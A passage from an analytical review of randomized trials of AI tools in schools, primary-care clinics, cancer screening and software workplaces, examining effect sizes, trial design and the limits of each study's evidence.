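Contractor and Reyes also ran a trial, with different results. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR) and write an essay on it. Half of the computer labs allowed AI and had ChatGPT open on every screen. The others forbade it and offered Google, Wikipedia and the library website. All the students then took a short test without any help. About a week later they came back, took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without help. They had not known that there would be further tests.

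Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the immediate test and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Cheating probably explains some of the immediate gain, since students in the AI labs broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that it accounts for about a fifth of that gain. No student broke the rules in the later session, so the later gain is less likely to reflect cheating, but it is also less certain (p = 0.068). The later essays were better too, by 0.24 SD, with similar uncertainty.

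Ordinary ChatGPT hurt Turkish pupils but helped American undergraduates, possibly in part because the two groups used it differently. Most of the Middlebury students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, and only 9 per cent used it purely to do the work. That 9 per cent handed in essays 1.5 SD better than the control group's, but their advantage had vanished a week later. Students who had asked for explanations stayed ahead on the test. This fits the explanation for the Turkish result, but how students used ChatGPT was not randomized, and 9 per cent of the users is fewer than ten people.

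Another difference is that the Middlebury students worked for a set time. They could not take the essay home and have ChatGPT write it in five minutes, and most of them used the full 35 minutes. Fixing the time is a sensible way to measure how much students learn from an hour with AI, but it excludes one of the main ways AI might reduce learning, which is by leading students to spend less time on their work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as everyone else did just as well. For this reason Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. Their trial is also closer to a laboratory study than a field experiment, since students worked on an assigned topic for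 a chance at lottery prizes rather than on their own courses.

### Teaching students how to use it

If the way students use a chatbot matters so much, changing it should change the result. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly varied how students used AI, including the Turkish comparison of two tutors. In four, students steered towards using AI as a tutor scored between 0.13 and 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In the other two, a guided tutor and written advice made no clear difference to what students learned.

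One of the four took place in an econometrics course at a selective Chilean university. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built a version of ChatGPT from ten semesters of course materials and held two lotteries among about 300 students. Before the midterm, winners of the first lottery received emails encouraging them to use the assistant. More of them used it, but their marks did not improve. Before the final exam, winners of a new lottery received emails on how to learn with it, for example by asking for practice questions and step-by-step reasoning. Their exam scores were 0.21 SD higher, and they were 12 percentage points more likely to pass.

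The midterm result only weakly supports Gallegos's conclusion that guidance matters more than adoption. The encouragement raised use by only 11 percentage points, so even if the assistant had improved each extra user's mark by half an SD, the average among encouraged students would have risen by only about 0.055 SD. With 101 students encouraged and 202 not, chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups by about 0.12 SD, so the midterm comparison could not have detected even a half-SD benefit to each extra user.

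On the final exam, by contrast, the effect looks too big. The guidance emails increased the share of students who described their use as tutor-like by about 10 percentage points. If the emails had worked only by getting those students to use AI like a tutor, each of them would have had to gain about 2 SD, the difference between an average student and one near the top of the year. More probably, the emails also helped students whose survey answers didn't change, or simply reminded people to study, or the estimate is partly due to chance.

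A larger trial, by Li, Liu and Ye, covered 583 students in 12 analytics courses. According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of their paper, students with standard ChatGPT scored 7 points higher during practice than students with a search engine, but 4 points lower on a pen-and-paper exam. Students whose chatbot had instructions to guide them without giving the final answer scored 9 points higher than the search-engine group on that exam. This would be a much better result than the Turkish one, where the guarded tutor only avoided the loss. The students rated the guided chatbot as more useful but then used the standard one 13 per cent more often, which suggests that students may not choose the better tutor for themselves. The review gets the authors' names wrong, so its figures deserve some caution.

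### What AI adds to educational software

Most trials so far compare AI with no AI. But many schools already own exercise software that marks answers and offers hints, and they need to know what AI would add to it. Suppose, hypothetically, that such software raises scores by 0.10 SD on its own and that an AI tutor inside it adds another 0.02. A trial that compares the software and tutor together with ordinary lessons would find a gain of 0.12 SD. The software's vendor could then truthfully say that pupils with its AI tutor learned more, although five-sixths of the gain would have happened without the AI.

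*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khan Academy, a widely used website of lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The schools already held daily remedial maths sessions, and randomly chosen pupils spent them on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which was set to coach them instead of giving answers. Over a school year, their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) more than those of other pupils. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomized trials in education that found a median effect of 0.10 SD.

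Oreopoulos and Low note that these gains resemble those from practising on Khan Academy without AI. Khanmigo may have added nothing, but it is hard to tell when the effects are this small. An AI contribution of 0.02 SD would be at least a quarter of the gain, yet far too small to detect by comparing estimates.

Pupils made little use of Khanmigo. Although 96 per cent tried it at least once, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low estimate the effect of a full year of active participation in the sessions at 0.14 SD. That estimate includes the effect of the Khan Academy exercises pupils did in the sessions, so schools can't use it to predict what pupils would gain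 from messaging Khanmigo more.

The direct way to find the AI's contribution is to give everyone the same software and randomly assign who gets the AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut et al., 2026) reports a trial of this kind with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, who used a maths practice platform called NUMI. Both groups had the same exercises, and for one group the support after a mistake came from an AI. Any systematic difference between the groups must therefore come from the AI, including any change it caused in how pupils worked. The trial also separately randomized which of two topics each pupil was given and whether pupils had to show mastery of a topic, measured as three correct answers in a row, before moving on. A test a week later covered both practised and unpractised material.

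Pupils with the AI spent longer on each question they got help with and attempted fewer questions, but they were more likely to correct a mistake on the next attempt. They were also more accurate on the questions they attempted, though this comparison is less reliable because the two groups didn't reach the same questions.

On the test a week later, pupils who had both the AI and the mastery rule had the most encouraging result, but their gain was only marginally significant and was concentrated on material they had practised. The mastery rule alone did not improve later scores. Because the trial covered several combinations of AI, rule and topic, one marginal gain could easily be due to chance. Oreopoulos and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that AI tutoring can add value to ordinary software if its structure makes pupils work through their mistakes. They may be right, but a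 large benefit would probably have been clearer in a trial of this size.

### Whole lessons built around AI

Google's trial in Sierra Leone found a much larger effect, but it changed much more than the software. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. In each school and grade, a randomly chosen half of the classes used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths periods. This feature makes Google's Gemini chatbot teach through questions. The other half had their normal lessons. After about nine weeks, the Gemini classes were ahead by 0.258 SD (interval 0.027 to 0.488).

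Pupils in the Gemini classes worked in pairs at a tablet or computer, one typing and the other taking notes. Their teachers prepared goals and opening questions for each lesson and led a class discussion afterwards. Someone at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. The research team gave the teachers of both groups the same day of training, so the training can't explain the difference. But the Gemini classes received the devices, pair work, lesson plans and AI together, so the trial can't separate their effects, and its authors say that the teachers' part was as essential as Gemini's. A comparison with the same paired lessons on tablets without a chatbot would have shown how much of the gain came from the AI.

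Google's team calculates that the gain over nine weeks equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress by the standards of low- and middle-income countries. This implies that a typical year in those countries raises scores by only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD, so the large figure reflects slow normal progress as well as the pupils' gain.

Pupils with higher starting scores gained more, and the effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in starting score. Assuming a linear relationship, a pupil one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while a pupil one SD below it gained only about 0.06 SD. Google's researchers wanted weaker pupils to gain more, and they suspect that motivation, digital literacy and reading hold those pupils back. In Turkey, the AI tutors narrowed the gap between weak and strong pupils during practice but not on the exam.

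#### What twelve hours of use achieved

The team had asked teachers for 12 hours of Gemini over the term, and 69 per cent of pupils got at least that much. For these 12 hours *Teaching with Gemini* reports a larger effect of 0.380 SD. This is an effect on the treated, where "treated" means that a pupil reached 12 hours, and the usual division roughly reproduces it:

$$\frac{0.258}{0.69} \approx 0.374.$$

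The small remaining difference presumably comes from details of the statistical model. The division is valid only if Gemini did nothing for the 31 per cent of pupils who used it for less than 12 hours. Yet a pupil who had 11 hours surely got something from them, if 12 hours are worth having. Let G be the average gain of pupils who reached 12 hours and g the average gain of the rest. Then

$$0.258 = 0.69\,G + 0.31\,g.$$

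G is 0.37 if g is zero, 0.33 if the others gained 0.10 SD, and 0.28 if they gained 0.20 SD. Whatever the value of g, G would not be the effect of 12 hours, because many pupils had more, and some classes used Gemini for over 24 hours.

Google's team also reports a gain of 0.016 SD per hour of use, or about 0.19 SD over twelve hours. That is half the estimate for reaching twelve hours, although both come from the same lottery and test scores. The hourly estimate assumes that every hour helps equally, while the other assumes that use has no effect until the twelfth hour. The lottery doesn't show which is closer to the truth, or whether more use would have helped more, because it determined only which classes had Gemini, not how long they used it. A school deciding whether to copy the programme should use the 0.258 SD estimate, which needs neither assumption.

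Use in Sierra Leone was far higher than in Tennessee, whichever figure one takes. Google's researchers had expected low use, because only about 5 per cent of people typically take up a new voluntary educational tool. Teachers in Sierra Leone put Gemini on the timetable, and pupils worked through it in pairs. Tennessee's practice sessions were also on the timetable, but a pupil could spend a whole session on exercises without writing to the tutor.

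This may partly explain the gap between 0.06 and 0.258 SD, but there are other possible explanations. Qualified teachers are scarce in rural Sierra Leone, so normal lessons may have been easier to improve on. Half of the Sierra Leonean test covered material from the weeks of the trial, whereas the Tennessee result is in national percentile ranks. The Sierra Leonean interval is also wide enough to include the Tennessee estimate, so the true effects may not differ.

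A World Bank trial in Nigeria produced a similar result. De Simone and colleagues had secondary pupils practise English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in teacher-guided after-school sessions. Contractor and Reyes report gains of 0.24 SD on an unaided English test and 0.21 SD on the school's regular end-of-term exam, based on 759 pupils. The exam result is more reassuring because nobody designed the exam for the trial. De Simone and colleagues also published a combined score that included knowledge of AI and digital skills. Contractor and Reyes leave it out of their comparison because the sessions taught those skills directly, so the score partly measures attendance. As in Sierra Leone, the gain reflects the whole programme, including any extra hours of English.

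### Search engines and human tutors as comparators

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of study mode, a setting in which ChatGPT leads students through material with questions and checks instead of just answering. More than 300 college students took part while preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The control group studied with Google, YouTube and similar resources. Students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics. They also scored higher in neuroscience, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

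OpenAI says technical problems left some students less time with study mode before the neuroscience exam. That may be why it helped less there, but students have technical problems outside trials too, so the effect of offering the tool should include them. The 15 per cent is a percentage of the average mark, so one can't compare it with the other trials without knowing how widely the marks varied. In the Turkish exam, a 17 per cent difference equalled 0.19 SD, but in a course where everyone scores between 60 and 80, the same percentage difference would be far larger in SD terms.

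Choosing a control group will get harder as more students use AI. OpenAI switched off the AI summaries in Google's search results for its control group, which allowed a clear comparison with studying without AI, but few students now study that way. At Middlebury, more than 80 per cent of students already used AI when Contractor and Reyes told half of their participants not to. Trials like these can help a university decide whether to ban AI. A student choosing between study mode and ordinary ChatGPT needs a trial that compares those two, and the Turkish results suggest that the difference could be considerable.

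Comparing AI with a human tutor is a much harder test. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of an AI model that Google had trained for teaching, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools who used Eedi, a maths website that offers tutoring by chat. When they moved on to a new topic, pupils who had received help from the AI solved 66.2 per cent of the problems, against 60.7 per cent for those who had chatted with human tutors alone. Human tutors praised the questions that the AI drafted, so people were involved in the AI's side of the trial as well. Google and Eedi conclude that the AI's pupils did at least as well on every measure, but, as with any small non-inferiority trial, the sample provides only modest evidence that AI is no worse than a tutor.

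In March 2026 OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford University were working on a much larger study in Estonia, which was to follow nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 for several months. It had no results yet. The study should be large enough to detect small effects, and it will also track persistence and motivation, which hardly any of the other trials measured.

### The results together

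Contractor and Reyes combine 14 trials that compared students with and without AI on unaided tests, and find an average gain of 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The 14 include the trials in Turkey, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but none by Contractor and Reyes. This is the best single estimate available of how much AI helps students learn, but it is probably too high. Six of the seven trials with fewer than 200 participants produced at least one estimate of 0.40 SD or more, while none of the seven larger trials did. Small trials give more erratic results, and researchers are more likely to publish the exciting ones, so this pattern often means that some small trials with disappointing results were never published.

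The average also leaves out trials whose control group had an active alternative, such as human tutoring or structured hints, so a school can't use it to compare AI with other help it could give its pupils. The table shows how much the main trials differ in what the control group received and in how long researchers waited before testing what students had learned.

| Trial | Comparator | AI present at the test? | Delay before the test | Effect |
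|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | Notes and textbook | No | None (same session) | −0.19 SD |
| Turkey, guarded tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | Notes and textbook | No | None (same session) | −0.01 SD |
| Middlebury (Contractor and Reyes) | Web and library without AI | No | None, then one week | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
| Chile, guidance emails (Gallegos) | Same assistant, no emails | No | Until the final exam | +0.21 SD |
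| Tennessee, Khanmigo (Oreopoulos and Low) | Usual remedial sessions | No | Progress tracked by term | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Tennessee, NUMI (Oreopoulos and colleagues) | Same software without AI | No | One week | Marginal gain, with mastery rule |
| Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*) | Normal lessons | No | End of a nine-week trial | +0.26 SD |
| Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues) | No AI sessions | No | End of the programme | +0.24 SD; +0.21 SD on school exam |
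| Study mode (OpenAI) | Search and video, AI summaries off | No | Exam after study sessions | No clear effect; about 15% higher |
| Bocconi (Asirvatham and colleagues) | No ChatGPT | Yes | None (same task) | +0.86 on a 1–5 scale |

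## Randomized trials in clinics and cancer screening

Better teaching can raise most pupils' test scores in a school trial, but most patients at a neighbourhood clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even excellent advice changes the final outcome for only a few. Researchers who test AI in medicine therefore tend to measure process outcomes, such as whether the clinician recorded the right diagnosis, and hope that better care will make patients healthier. Two studies of one AI tool in Kenya measured both the care and patient outcomes.

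### The first study of AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in the Nairobi area. Its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and handle everything from coughs to high blood pressure. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes during the visit. When the officer finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must read before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision.

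In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Most of its authors work for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI helped pay for the study. Independent physicians reviewed records of 5,666 visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

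One in 14 is about 7 percentage points, so a 13 per cent reduction implies that the reviewers found treatment errors in about 55 per cent of visits without AI. Yet when Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3 per cent of those whose clinicians had no AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had it. That difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the errors evidently did no harm that patients noticed within eight days. Some were omissions, such as failing to record a follow-up plan, which may or may not matter later.

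The reviewers also saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so a clinician who had always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer would appear to make fewer errors after starting to use the tool. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32 per cent, as one would expect if part of the improvement was in note-taking.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes how much the tool depended on coaching. In the first month, clinicians with and without the tool left red-alert problems uncorrected at similar rates, in 35 to 40 per cent of visits. Penda then had colleagues explain the tool, coached individual clinicians on using it and publicly recognized those who used it well. The share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40 per cent among those without it, so the study largely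 measures the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

The share of visits in which clinicians with AI triggered a red alert also fell over the weeks, from 45 to 35 per cent. The clinicians may have been learning medicine from the tool, or only learning which omissions trigger an alert. Learning medicine from it would be the opposite of the loss of skill that researchers have reported among endoscopists who use AI.

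### Raw and adjusted results in the 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second study at Penda's clinics, which followed patients more closely. The Gates Foundation funded the study, and the global health non-profit PATH sponsored it. From April to July 2025, 52 randomly chosen clinical officers worked with AI Consult and 51 worked without it. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing whether the patient's clinician had AI Consult.

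The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group a patient was in, made the final judgement.

Of the 9,347 patients in the analysis, treatment failed for 2.2 per cent with AI (102 of 4,693) and 2.0 per cent without it (94 of 4,654), so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95 per cent interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI. The odds ratio is the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) with AI divided by the odds without it. When failures are this rare, a ratio of 0.77 means roughly a 23 per cent lower risk. The interval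 includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is not statistically significant.

Public accounts of the trial report different numbers. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the 2.2 and 2.0 per cent figures, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23 per cent decrease. Both are correct, but a reader who saw only one could be misled about which group did better.

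The two results can point in opposite directions because the lottery assigned clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients in the trial saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose treatment failed more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because its patients were sicker. Those failures would make AI look worse in the raw comparison. The table below uses the real patient counts from these two clinics but invented failure counts.

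| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) | 16 of 401 (4.0%) |
| Pipeline | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Both together | 34 of 1,178 (2.9%) | 24 of 986 (2.4%) |

In this example, patients with AI do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them go to the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

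Individual clinicians can distort the raw figures in the same way. Each saw about 90 of the trial's patients on average, and a busy clinician with unusually difficult cases could shift a whole group's failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each clinic and clinician a separate baseline failure rate and estimates the effect of AI after allowing for these differences.

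The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide, but it is still uncertain. With only 196 failures, or about two per clinician, the model had little information about individual clinicians. Its estimates favour AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but some of that agreement arises because a model of this kind pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. The raw totals differ by only eight failures, so a few unrecorded ones could have changed the comparison.

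### Better records and no clear change for patients

The family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits, again without knowing whether the clinician had AI. The table shows these ratings alongside patient outcomes. A ratio above 1 favours AI in the first five rows, and a ratio below 1 favours AI in the last two.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
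| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

AI clearly improved what clinicians wrote, but the trial found no clear change in anything patients experienced. The lack of a clear change in satisfaction is the least surprising, since patients never saw the tool and the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

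Clinicians often did not act on good advice, which may be part of the explanation. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent, and the physicians thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72 per cent. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to learn what it does under ordinary conditions.

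The records may have improved more than the care did. The software let clinicians copy AI suggestions into their notes, so reviewers may partly have been grading GPT-4o's own text. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*) tested this in Nigerian clinics by having physicians on site assess the same patients as the health workers. After feedback from a language model, the health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the AI-assisted plans, as the Kenyan reviewers had, but the physicians on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The laboratory results were also mixed. With AI, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more anaemia and urinary infection tests that did, and they did not detect significantly more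 illness.

The Nigerian result makes it harder to treat better notes as a stand-in for better health, though it doesn't show that the Kenyan improvements were limited to the notes. Many illnesses seen in primary care, such as colds, clear up by themselves whether or not the diagnosis is accurate. Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham statement that even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore produce only a small change in outcomes.

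The tool may have saved money. GPT-4o cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group (interval 4 to 25 cents). The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the 4 cents do not include the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### Why the trial settles neither claim

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The lower end of the interval for the odds ratio is 0.55, so a halving now looks unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. If AI cuts failures by 23 per cent, a trial this precise would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in three. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

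The trial may also have understated any benefit. It began five days after the first study ended, so some control clinicians had probably been using AI Consult until the week before and may have kept habits they learned from it. That would shrink the measured difference, as would conversations between clinicians in the two groups.

The paper's abstract states that AI assistance "was safe", but its discussion says that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety, because the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms and had no non-inferiority margin. Death or hospital admission followed 14 visits with AI and 17 without. The interval for that comparison, from 0.30 to 1.94, is compatible with AI preventing more than two-thirds of these events or nearly doubling them. An independent review attributed none of them to the tool, which is reassuring about blatant mistakes. But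 a reviewer would struggle to spot cases where the clinician might have examined the patient again if the signal had not been green.

Two independent academics calculated for PATH that detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, has since estimated that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000, according to Michigan Public. The trial recruited about 9,700 patients in 12 weeks, and at that rate recruiting 139,000 would take more than three years. The team decided not to extend the trial.

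### A cancer-screening trial with a margin

Researchers in Sweden did set a margin in advance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the AI group, the software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers.

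The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The number of cancers found at screening can be misleading, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to harm the woman, and finding more of those does not help her. Interval cancers are a better measure because they were noticed without screening.

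The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20 per cent, so the trial had to rule out a rise of more than a fifth in the rate of interval cancers. At the control group's rate, a rise of a fifth would be about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just under 1.20, so screening with AI was non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it was superior, because the confidence interval includes 1.

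Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of all cancers diagnosed at or after screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. These percentages imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Interval cancers, however, fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Most of the extra cancers found with AI would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some of them may never have needed treatment.

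The interval cancers are weak evidence for the more hopeful reading. With AI, fewer had spread into the surrounding tissue (75 against 89) and fewer were large (38 against 48), though chance could explain both differences. Deaths from breast cancer would be better evidence, but counting them would take many more years. AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, so the finding that it was no worse is already useful.

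The Swedish trial had about eleven times as many participants as the Kenyan one, but interval cancers are so rare that it recorded slightly fewer events, about 175 compared with 196 treatment failures in the Kenyan trial. The two main estimates are therefore about equally precise. If Agweyu and colleagues had set the same 20 per cent margin in advance, they could have claimed non-inferiority for treatment failure, because their upper limit of 1.08 was well within it. Their trial would still have provided little evidence about deaths and hospital admissions, where the upper limit was 1.94.

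### Chatbots for patients

AI Consult and the Swedish software advise professionals, but two Chinese trials, run by overlapping teams, tested chatbots that patients used themselves. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of these trials, which studied 2,069 patients waiting to see specialists at two busy hospitals. Before seeing the specialist, a randomly chosen third of the patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA on their own, and another third did so with help from a member of staff. PreA asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist.

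Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it, a reduction of 29 per cent. The reduction was about 24 per cent when the time specialists spent reading the reports was included. Patients who used PreA rated communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 in the control group. Specialists rated the reports at 3.69 for helping to coordinate care, against 1.73 for the control reports.

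These ratings deserve some caution because patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, and the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been more useful. Shorter consultations help a crowded hospital, but they help the patient only if the care is at least as good, and the trial did not track whether patients recovered. The specialists' notes were so similar with and without PreA that the researchers could not reliably tell them apart. This suggests that the chatbot did not mislead doctors, but it is not evidence that their decisions improved.

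The other trial tested lessons in using a chatbot, with no comparison to ordinary care. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,113 people in 11 provinces. Everyone used the chatbot, P&P Care, but only a randomly chosen group first received short lessons on how to use it. Assessors who read the conversations scored people's awareness of their health needs at 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People's ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly. The trial is therefore good evidence that lessons improve conversations with a chatbot, but it can't show whether people are better off for having the chatbot.

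Li and colleagues had wanted to include usual care, but doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded. They instead compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recorded clinic visits and 110 online consultations with doctors, and assessors rated the chatbot higher on diagnosis and choice of tests. Patients were not randomly assigned to the chatbot or a doctor for this comparison, so the groups may have differed. Transcripts also leave out much of what a doctor learns in person. In 39 per cent of the clinic visits, the clinician did a physical check, such as listening to the chest, which a chatbot cannot do.

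### Written scenarios and real patients

Neither Chinese trial had an independent record of what was wrong with each patient. Researchers can solve this problem by using fictional patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the scenario study that Mukundan and colleagues cite, took this approach. Doctors wrote the cases and agreed on what the person in each should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. People who consulted one of three language models identified conditions less accurately than people in the control group, who used their usual resources, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

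Given the full text of a case, the models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one about 69 per cent of the time, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants named one in their final answers less than 35 per cent of the time, which was a larger drop. The models typically offered about two possible conditions, of which only a third were correct, and participants were not good at choosing between them. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among participants with a model.

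Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, and they did poorly on different cases than people did. A company that tested its medical chatbot only on simulated users could therefore overestimate how well it works and look for problems in the wrong cases.

The study is weaker evidence about sick people who consult a chatbot. A participant paid £2.25 to imagine a headache can't check whether light makes it worse when the chatbot asks, and may not care much about the answer. Someone in real pain can give details that the scenarios leave out, though fear may make them describe their symptoms badly. The researchers collected their data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but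 don't know whether people will get better results from them.

A newer product, ChatGPT Health, made errors even when tested without human users. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, describes a test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it written cases. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended seeking care within a day or two instead of immediately. Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, advises patients not to rely on public chatbots for such decisions yet, and thinks the real test is how they perform with actual patients. Drawing on the Nigerian study, researchers could randomly assign people with real symptoms to consult a chatbot or their usual sources, record what each person decides to do, and then have a physician examine everyone.

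## Randomized trials in workplaces and hiring

The Kenyan clinic trial provided little evidence about deaths or hospital admissions because so few occurred. Workplace researchers rarely have this problem. Software companies record every change their programmers make, so researchers can measure output week by week at almost no cost. This is probably one reason so many workplace trials study programmers. Employers pay for output, but programmers may care more about their pay, their skills, the strain of the work or whether they keep their jobs, and few trials measure any of these.

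### Giving the tool to some developers

The largest study combines three trials that Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023, when each was deciding how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines of code. It was far simpler than today's coding agents, so the results mainly show what early tools did. Microsoft and Accenture gave it to randomly chosen developers and made the rest wait for months. The manufacturer invited its teams in random order over about six weeks.

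*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the records of 4,867 developers. The main outcome is the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the shared code, that a developer completes per week. The paper treats each pull request as one finished task. The intervals and weights below follow from its estimates and standard errors.

| Company | Change in tasks completed, among adopters | 95% interval | Weight in the average |
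|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | +54% | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | +26% | +6% to +46% | |

The combined estimate, an increase of 26 per cent with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, became one of the best-known numbers about AI at work. It is good evidence that Copilot increased the number of pull requests developers completed, but the size of the increase is imprecise, even with thousands of developers, because their output varies so widely. Before the trial, the average developer at Microsoft completed 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and in most weeks a developer completed none.

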